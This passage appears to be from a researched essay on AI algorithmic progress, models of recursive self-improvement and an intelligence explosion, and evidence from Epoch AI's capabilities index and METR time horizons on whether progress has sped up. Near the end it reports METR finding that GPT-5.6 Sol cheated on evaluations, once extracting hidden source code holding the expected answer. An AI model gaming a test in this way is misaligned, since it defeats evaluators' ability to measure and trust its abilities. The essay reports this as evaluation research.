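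Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this more thoroughly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed recent improvements from a small transformer and compared it with an LSTM, the older type of network that transformers replaced. Most single improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, raised it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

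The missing gains seem to come from scale. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss got lower and the runs got larger. Extending the two curves to the compute of 2023 gives these gains:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain in 2023 |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 |
| From Kaplan's to Hoffmann's split between network size and text | 3.7 |
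| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains, though they noted this estimate might be too low if its design also made it easier to use more compute.

The weakest part of the analysis is its extrapolation to the table's $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, since the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the LSTM runs used less than $10^{17}$ FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* criticises this leap of five orders of magnitude, over which a small error in either slope becomes a large error in the result. An earlier version of the work, still described in its conference listing, gave a total of 6,930. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that LSTMs might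 scale better if they were tuned as carefully as transformers.

Their experiments leave out better data, which may matter more than either network design or scale. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in training runs of up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Newer data gave a gain of 12.0 on a set of easy tests, and newer model designs gave 3.7. They warn that careful selection of text may help large networks less. They think model research was valuable mainly because it made large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable.

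Scale may matter more than Gundlach and colleagues assumed. They counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a fixed gain of two. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. The gain is 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one study and 20 at $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning with an automatic check works badly for models below a certain size because they find too few right answers to learn from, though nobody has measured this as cleanly.

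### What small experiments can miss

A research team, human or artificial, can't test every idea in a full-sized training run. With $10^{27}$ FLOP, it could run a million tests of $10^{21}$ FLOP each, but only a hundred of $10^{25}$. If the best methods look useless in small tests, an AI system with a fixed supply of hardware would have trouble finding them. Josephson concludes that this makes rapid self-improvement through software alone less likely.

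A reply in the forum discussion of Josephson's post points out that researchers first found the post's three largest advances, the transformer, mixture-of-experts and multi-query attention, in small experiments. Those runs used about $10^{19}$ FLOP or less, roughly eight orders of magnitude below the largest runs of 2026. Multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent advance that the Chicago team tested, and it is meant to make a finished model more efficient to run, which training loss doesn't measure. The reply argues that a method whose value grows with scale can still be easy to spot if the trend is predictable.

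An invented method shows what this takes. A gain below 1 means that it is worse than the old method.

| Compute used in the test (FLOP) | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 0.2 |
| $10^{17}$ | 0.3 |
| $10^{18}$ | 0.5 |
| $10^{21}$ | 2 |
| $10^{24}$ | 8 |
| $10^{27}$ | 32 |

The method needs twice the compute at $10^{18}$, so a researcher who runs only that test will drop it. A researcher who runs the first three tests will see the gain rise about 1.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute, and can predict that the method will break even at around $3 \times 10^{19}$. The final gain is harder to predict. If the gain rises 1.4-fold each time instead of 1.6-fold, it will be about 10 at $10^{27}$ instead of 32.

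Real forecasts of this kind have a mixed record. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute. But Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says in a quote published by Epoch AI that many ideas look good at small scale and fail at large scale. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering the training text helped small runs but hurt large ones. A system that relied on small tests would therefore discard some good methods and adopt some bad ones. Medium-sized tests could reduce both kinds of error, and leading developers can run them. Josephson notes that their "small" experiments may use hundreds of the best chips.

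### Growth after the threshold

Test scores can jump without any change in the underlying rate of improvement. In the ten-part example, each tenfold increase in compute halves the error rate on each part before, during and after the jump, which is only the point where the improvement becomes visible in the score. The jump can still have large practical effects, because people will use a model that gets 60% of its answers right for work they wouldn't give to one that gets 11% right.

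A method whose advantage grows with compute can change the growth rate of effective compute, but only once. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the training compute of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. As the runs get larger, a modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows 63% a year without any new discovery. Measured against LSTMs, effective compute therefore grows about 6.7-fold a year. The switch to transformers raised the rate to this level, where it stayed. Measured against an ordinary transformer, the same modern models have a constant twofold gain, so this measure shows no algorithmic progress over time.

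Growth would keep accelerating only if researchers kept finding designs that benefit even more from scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested improvements made to the transformer since 2017 and found that they barely changed its slope. The extra growth also depends on hardware. Using figures from the earlier version of their work, Forethought calculates that algorithms became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 with growing compute, but would have become only 155 times as efficient if compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Most of that smaller gain also came from the switch to transformers. Forethought adds that much larger computers might reveal better methods that nobody can detect today, but we can't tell from past results whether such methods exist.

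Bostrom expected progress to speed up after AI reached human level, because recursive self-improvement could then begin. This kind of threshold doesn't depend on the brain's exact speed. Crossing it could change the growth rate more than once, because each improvement would add to the research effort behind the next.

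## When AI systems do the research that improves AI

AI research improves the software behind AI systems, including the methods that train them, whereas self-play improves only the player. When AI systems do this research, they can make the same hardware support more or better AI systems doing research in the next round.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at all intellectual work. Since designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky expected this explosion to take weeks or hours rather than years.

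Others doubted that such a loop could start. J. Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI: An Analysis* (2007) discusses the "bootstrap fallacy", the critics' name for the belief that a program could learn and improve itself without limit. The critics could point to half a century of failed attempts. Those failures are weak evidence about today's systems, which already do some AI research. But even if such a loop exists, Good's conclusion doesn't follow. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, progress slows even though the researchers keep getting better.

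### A model of the loop

Let $A$ be the level of software, measured as the amount of research AI systems can do on fixed hardware. The basic model assumes that AI systems do all the research and that hardware doesn't grow.

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The model describes this with a power law, where $E$ is all the research effort so far:

$$A \propto E^{\,r}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad E \propto A^{1/r}$$

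The exponent $r$ stands for the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative effort doubles once.

Each doubling of software therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before. But the AI workforce now gets through twice as much research per month, so the time needed changes by a factor of

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}.$$

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months:

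| $r$ | Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Doubling times in months | Growth of software in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 68-fold |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 8-fold |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 4-fold |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, but growth accelerates if the workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find. This happens with $r = 2$, where the doubling times add up to 41 months, after which the formula gives infinity. With $r = 0.5$, software grows only linearly, gaining the same amount every year.

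### Felten's objection

The computer scientist Ed Felten argued against faster-than-exponential growth in a series of blog posts in 2018. If a machine improves at a rate proportional to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially, like savings at a fixed rate of interest. This kind of feedback need not cause a sudden explosion, since savings in an account that pays 1% also grow exponentially, but slowly.

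Felten was right that feedback alone doesn't produce acceleration. But improvement at a rate exactly proportional to the current level is the case $r = 1$, and self-improvement doesn't require $r$ to be 1. Human population growth is a historical precedent for a higher value. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) points out that the population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people could farm more land, and they also came up with more ideas for farming it better. Population growth accelerated over those five doublings but has slowed since then.

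Growth can also accelerate without ever heading for infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A \ln A.$$

Starting from 2, this quantity reaches about 7, 168 and 1.1 million after one, two and three units of time. It outgrows every exponential but stays finite at every date. Such growth could occur if each AI researcher's productivity were proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers. Only a narrow range of equations behaves this way, but it shows that growth can accelerate without a literal singularity.

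### Forethought's estimates

Fully automated AI research doesn't exist yet, so nobody can measure its $r$. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) instead estimates $r$ from data on human research, roughly by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For a typical family of algorithms, efficiency on large problems rose 28% a year, while the number of people working on such software in the United States rose about 7% a year, which gives an $r$ of about 4.

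Most of the other estimates come from statistical work by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Forethought relies most on image recognition, where the 90% range for $r$ is 0.8 to 2.4, and then adjusts that range. Counting gains beyond better training methods, such as better fine-tuning and faster models, might double $r$. New software also gives models new abilities, which efficiency measures mostly leave out, so $r$ might double again. The adjusted range is about 1 to 4. But all the data come from a time when hardware was growing quickly, and part of the software progress may have depended on that growth. For fixed hardware, Forethought lowers the range to between 0.5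 and 2.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance that software progress would accelerate, at least at first. Forethought puts the chance at about 50% in its note on acceleration.

These figures are close to even odds because the data can't reliably show whether $r$ is above or below 1. Even the unadjusted range for image recognition includes values on both sides of 1, and each adjustment is a guess about a factor of two. The number of researchers is a crude measure of effort because it ignores how good they are. Image recognition is also an unreliable guide to language models, as the error in Cotra's forecast showed.

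The basic model also treats better software mainly as a larger workforce. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. This result may be a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent. But evidence about the effect of doubling the number of researchers may not apply to making each researcher twice as good, or vice versa.

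### A faster pace and a rising pace

Davidson and Houlden simulate what would happen after an AI company could replace every researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold hardware fixed and repeatedly draw three uncertain quantities at random: the initial speed-up of software progress (between 2 and 32, with a median of 8), $r$, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits (which they put at between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude). In each simulation, $r$ falls a little with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

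Their formula for the change in doubling time has an extra factor in the exponent:

$$2^{\,p\,(1/r-1)}$$

The factor $p$ is below 1 because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other's work, and because adding researchers doesn't add compute. It affects how sharply growth accelerates, but not whether it accelerates. With $r = 2$, lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.5 changes successive doubling times from 12, 8.5 and 6 months to 12, 10.1 and 8.5 months.

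In the simulations, software improvements alone have about a 60% chance of producing at least three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 40% chance of producing three years of progress within four months. The chance of at least ten years of progress in one year is about 20%. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

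Much of this speed comes from a one-time jump, when a much larger AI workforce replaces people, and doesn't require growth to keep accelerating afterward. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress, so three years of total progress equal six years of software progress. If software progress held steady at the median speed-up of 8, one year would deliver eight years of software progress, or four years of total progress.

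Progress can be very fast for a while even as it slows. If software doubles in the first month and $r$ is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Forethought calculates that software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. Someone who watched only that year might mistake this slowing progress for an explosion.

### Experiments need compute

AI researchers learn by training models, so adding researchers may just mean longer waits for chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model.

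How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which economists write as $\sigma$. It measures how easily one input can stand in for another. When $\sigma$ is above 1, plenty of research labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute, for example through better-designed experiments. When $\sigma$ is below 1, the scarce input eventually sets the limit. This illustration gives labour and compute equal weight and holds compute fixed:

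| Research labour | Research output if $\sigma = 2$ | If $\sigma = 1$ | If $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 2.00 |

In the last column, a workforce a thousand times larger produces not quite twice the output. Research effort then stops growing, so progress slows whatever the value of $r$.

Davidson and Houlden assume $\sigma = 1$, which means that holding compute fixed lowers $r$ but does not cap research output. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling the workforce alone raises output only 1.4-fold, so an $r$ of 2 measured while both grew together would fall to 1 at fixed compute. The assumption that $\sigma = 1$ is one of the most important in their model, and there is little evidence for it.

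Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate $\sigma$ from how AI companies divided their budgets as the relative prices of labour and compute changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If they do, a fixed stock of chips can run fewer and fewer of them. If researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, the same chips can run more every year, because better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs.

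Many past advances helped only at large scale, which favours the second possibility. But an appendix to Cunningham and colleagues' paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected large runs. With fixed hardware, AI systems would have a reason to search for methods that make better use of small runs. That is plausible, but the past record can't show how many such methods exist.

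Training time is a separate limit, because a new model can't help with research until it is trained, and a large run takes months. Forethought replies that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs. After a 30-fold gain, for instance, they could train in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. They could also improve the tools around a model without retraining it.

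*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that this delay determines whether the most extreme forecasts are possible. It defines the generation time as the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero. If it can't fall below, say, one month, there are at most twelve generations in a year, and ability stays finite however large each step is. Growth could still accelerate, but only if the steps kept getting larger.

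### What growing hardware changes

Hardware would probably keep growing after AI systems took over the research, so steady growth is possible even when $r$ is below 1. Suppose $r = 0.5$ and hardware doubles every year. Software can then double every year too, because twice the hardware running software that is twice as good does four times the research, which is exactly the increase needed for the next software doubling.

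More generally, each doubling of hardware supports $r/(1-r)$ doublings of software, which is one doubling at $r = 0.5$, four at $r = 0.8$ and nine at $r = 0.9$. A loop slightly too weak to sustain itself can still multiply the effect of hardware growth many times. Growth is still exponential at a steady rate, and it speeds up only if hardware growth does.

Hardware growth could speed up if AI systems also designed and built the chips. Forethought estimates $r$ separately for each part of the process. For chip technology, its estimate from past data is about 5 when all research inputs count, or 3 when only human labour does. Better chips also make it possible to train more capable models, which might double the 3 to 6. Forethought then lowers the 6 to about 4 because the easiest gains are gone. For chip production, robots that build factories and more robots would give an $r$ of about 1, and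 any improvement in the robots would raise it.

The $r$ values of connected loops add together. If software grows as $E^{0.6}$ and chip technology also grows as $E^{0.6}$, together they supply research in proportion to $E^{1.2}$, which is enough for acceleration, though neither loop is enough alone. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology combined and 90% when AI also automates chip production. These estimates come from what Forethought labels a rough research note, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles.

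Growth can start slowly even when $r$ is high. $r$ determines whether each doubling is shorter than the last, but the length of the first one depends on how quickly companies can build factories and power plants. Davidson's earlier model included hardware and much of the economy. *The AI explosion might never happen*, a forum post about that model, reports that its median estimate was 2.9 years between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years.

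Better models also bring in revenue and investment that pay for more compute. This financial loop already exists. Cunningham and colleagues include it in their theory but leave it out of their calculation, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether current AI systems meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress would speed up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI estimates for each model from many benchmarks.

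Their calculation, from September 2026, assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. This makes $r$ equal to 1, so each doubling of efficiency requires twice the research effort. A doubling of efficiency also adds about 4.5 ECI points. To sustain acceleration, those 4.5 points must therefore at least double research effort, or increase it by roughly 15% per point.

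They then estimate how much each point has added to productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's staff later reported that a more recent model made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold. In the basic model, with every other input fixed, each doubling would take about a third longer than the last.

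The fourfold figure is probably too high because it comes from a survey of people's own impressions. It also describes their work with AI, and speeding up that work raises research output by a smaller factor when experiments still need compute. For both reasons, the true figure is likely below 9%.

The threshold of 15% is uncertain as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress of 3, 3.5 and 10 times a year, where the two higher ones cover more than pretraining. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Changing these inputs moves the threshold a long way (the sixfold growth in the last row is only an illustration):

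| Efficiency growth per year | Research effort growth per year | $r$ | Needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 2.1 | 7% |
| 3 times | 6 times | 0.6 | 25% |

With tenfold growth in efficiency, 9% per point would be enough. The paper's conclusion that the loop is still too weak therefore depends on which estimate of past software progress is right.

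An average since early 2025 can also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is increasing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which explains the same model, METR says it can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion in September 2026, he calculates that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, it would need to be only about 1.7 times stronger. A lower estimate of how much AI helps would close most of that gap. In a METR survey, technical workers put their own gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times. If that applied to AI researchers over the same 16 points, the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7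 times stronger.

Naam also cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Without human help, the models finished only 86% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. This suggests that full automation is far off, but it doesn't directly measure the strength of the loop, because a model that needs frequent help can still save researchers a lot of time.

### Why the forecasts disagree

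The calculations differ partly because they start from different situations. Forethought starts after AI has taken over all the research, when doubling software by definition doubles the AI workforce. Cunningham and colleagues start from the present, when people still do much of the work and better software therefore raises total effort by less. The loop could be too weak to sustain itself today but become strong enough as AI systems take over more tasks. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR has since found AI progress at Anthropic running at about twice its earlier rate, but a loop too weak to sustain itself can also speed up progress.

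Naam also disagrees with Forethought about what would happen after full automation. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he argues that many AI agents working in parallel solve more problems in less time, but that their advantage on harder problems shrinks quickly and may disappear. If he is right, doubling the number of AI researchers adds far less than Forethought's central estimates assume. *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that repetition and waste grow as developers add agents.

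An experiment by METR, described in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, supports this view for one task. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors improved the same program at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, and a better model might find improvements that this one missed.

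Researchers also disagree about which parts of the work AI can improve. Suppose a training method uses half its compute on a step that AI systems can speed up and half on one they can't. Even if the first step came to need no compute, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the remaining steps hold it back. They also think AI could improve quickly at tasks with clear checks, such as programming, but more slowly at less well-defined work.

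*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, since ideas get harder to find even when $r$ is 2. The article also reports the opposing view of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI systems went from unreliable arithmetic to major results within a few years. He expects AI systems that work fast and persistently to find many easy improvements that people have missed.

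*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* says that experts "disagree wildly" about how much a huge AI workforce would speed up progress. An AI company could test this by randomly varying how much labour and compute its research teams get and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues note that this would be expensive and suggest cutting the cost by using AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

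## Has the growth of language-model capability sped up?

Language models have improved faster since 2024 than they did before, at least in programming and mathematics. The change looks more like a single increase from one steady rate to a higher one than a continuing acceleration. Publicly known models show no clear second increase in the rate in 2026, though some of the tests that would reveal one are now too easy for the newest models.

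Most of the evidence comes from two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

### How METR measures time horizons

METR has skilled people do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. One way to write the curve is

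$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where $P$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$. The number $b$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because $P$ is one half when $t = h$. With $h$ at one hour and $b = 1$, the curve gives these chances:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 80% |
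| 30 minutes | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% |
| 16 hours | 6% |

This model's 80% horizon is 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Real models' success rates can fall much more gradually as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of at least 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about one hour.

In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explains that a time horizon refers to the amount of human work a model can replace at a given success rate. A horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 12 hours. When models solve a task, they usually do so much faster than people.

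### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on it and strong models all score near 100%, so it can't track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way to join many benchmarks into one scale, which Epoch AI uses for the ECI. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

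$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

$C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply the score rises with ability. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. A program searches for the values of all three that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The program doesn't use release dates or compute, so a steady trend over time isn't built into the method.

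The units are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving every $\alpha$. On Epoch AI's version of the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. As with Elo ratings, each added point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor. If ECI rises linearly over time, those odds therefore grow exponentially.

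One number can't describe a model fully. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses pictures.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of growth had changed on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems.

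The choice of models can affect the result because a period with many releases gets more weight in a fit. Epoch AI therefore repeated the analysis using only models that set a new record, only the main numbered releases from three developers, and two versions of a daily record. The main conclusions held each time.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line. Another used separate lines for models that reason at length before answering and models that don't. A third could change slope at break points, and the other five bent upwards smoothly, including a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

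A more flexible curve can usually fit past data more closely, whether or not it predicts future data well. So the researchers fitted each curve only to earlier models and tested how well it predicted the next six months. They then added the next observation and repeated the test.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best overall. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others had. On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best. That benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions developers have been training for. It also covers only about a year before reasoning models arrived, so the comparison could easily have missed a change.

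The result is strong evidence against one constant rate since 2023. It is much weaker evidence about whether growth instead followed two straight lines, which would mean the acceleration is over, or an upward-bending curve, which would mean it continues. Several of the curves also predicted well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it can't pin down a precise growth rate.

In a separate analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the ECI began rising faster in April 2024. By its estimate, the index has since gained about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

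Reasoning models could still have caused the break, even though its estimated date, April 2024, is eight months before OpenAI released o1, its first full reasoning model. If scores jump and then rise more steeply, the line fitted to the later scores crosses the earlier line before the date of the jump. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, each point of the jump moves the crossing about seven weeks earlier, so a jump of a few points could make the break seem to come several months too soon.

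### The ECI in 2026

The gain per year has hardly changed. Epoch AI's September 2026 update of the trend gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

Growth rates calculated between individual models are too noisy to show a change of about 4 points a year. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. These scores suggest acceleration, from about 12 points a year over the first interval to 16 over the second. But if o1 had scored three points lower, the first rate would also have been 16.

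### METR's doubling times

In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) estimates these doubling times for the 50% horizon:

| Starting point of the trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth is faster in the periods that start later, which is consistent with acceleration. But the periods overlap, so the three growth rates aren't independent evidence of it, and the rate for the shortest period is based on the fewest models.

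In March 2026, METR corrected its analysis, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This barely changes the trend. At 89 days per doubling, horizons double about 8.2 times in two years. Lowering the final horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, so if the older values stayed the same, the doubling time would rise to about 93 days.

The errors in individual horizons are much larger. METR says its error bars have usually spanned about a factor of two in each direction, and they are wider for newer models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A factor-of-two error in the last horizon would put the doubling time measured over two years between about 79 and 101 days, still well below 196 days.

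The human times are uncertain too. For each task, METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded, or an estimate if nobody did. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, but an error that makes every horizon too short by the same factor does not change how fast they grow.

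If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short. The horizons of recent models would then also be too short, and growth would have been faster than the table shows. METR hasn't published the data needed to test this.

### Why the newest horizons are unreliable

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by 2026 it was running out of them. Its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes work on longer ones. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, but METR had timed people on only five of these.

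*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) concludes that nobody can tell whether an apparent speed-up in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2 from two months earlier. But the interval around that estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours. Because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, METR could say little about the upper limit of its horizon.

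METR now considers values above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, only a lower bound of 16 hours.

Cheating can also make a model's time horizon harder to measure. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reports that the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

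On 20 November 2026, METR published further results, from longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The post's full title describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". Some capabilities have continued along an exponential path, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Continuing on that path is fast progress but not a further acceleration.

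### Did Mythos begin a new acceleration?

Mythos is the best candidate for a second change of pace. Soon after its release, Todd examined it in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Outside estimates put it at about 161 ECI points, which is on trend, but Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months.

From that version, Todd predicted an 80% horizon of around six hours and called the result a key thing to watch. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the result was four hours. That is still about four times the figure for Opus 4.6, which was only two months older.

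Todd thinks the most likely explanations are chance and an unusually large training run. Mythos cost users about five times as much as the previous model, which suggests it was about five times as large. A company can't repeat an increase like that every two months. Anthropic had also been behind on the ECI, so part of its gain was catching up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress is accelerating, but he accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The argument for a continuing acceleration depends mainly on models that Anthropic had not released.

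When a smaller company catches up with a larger one by growing faster, their combined revenue can accelerate even if neither company's growth rate rises. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company earns 4 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their total goes from 5 to 24, 149 and 1,172. Its yearly growth rises from 4.8-fold to 6.2-fold and then 7.9-fold because the faster-growing company makes up more of the total each year.

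### Comparing points with hours

Ho and colleagues found a simple link between their ability scores and METR's horizons. With $C$ in the units of their paper, the horizon in minutes is about

$$h = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}.$$

The formula matches METR's estimates closely for three well-known models, partly because the researchers fitted it to METR's data:

| Model | ECI points | Ability score $C$ | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate, rounded |
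|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 4 minutes |
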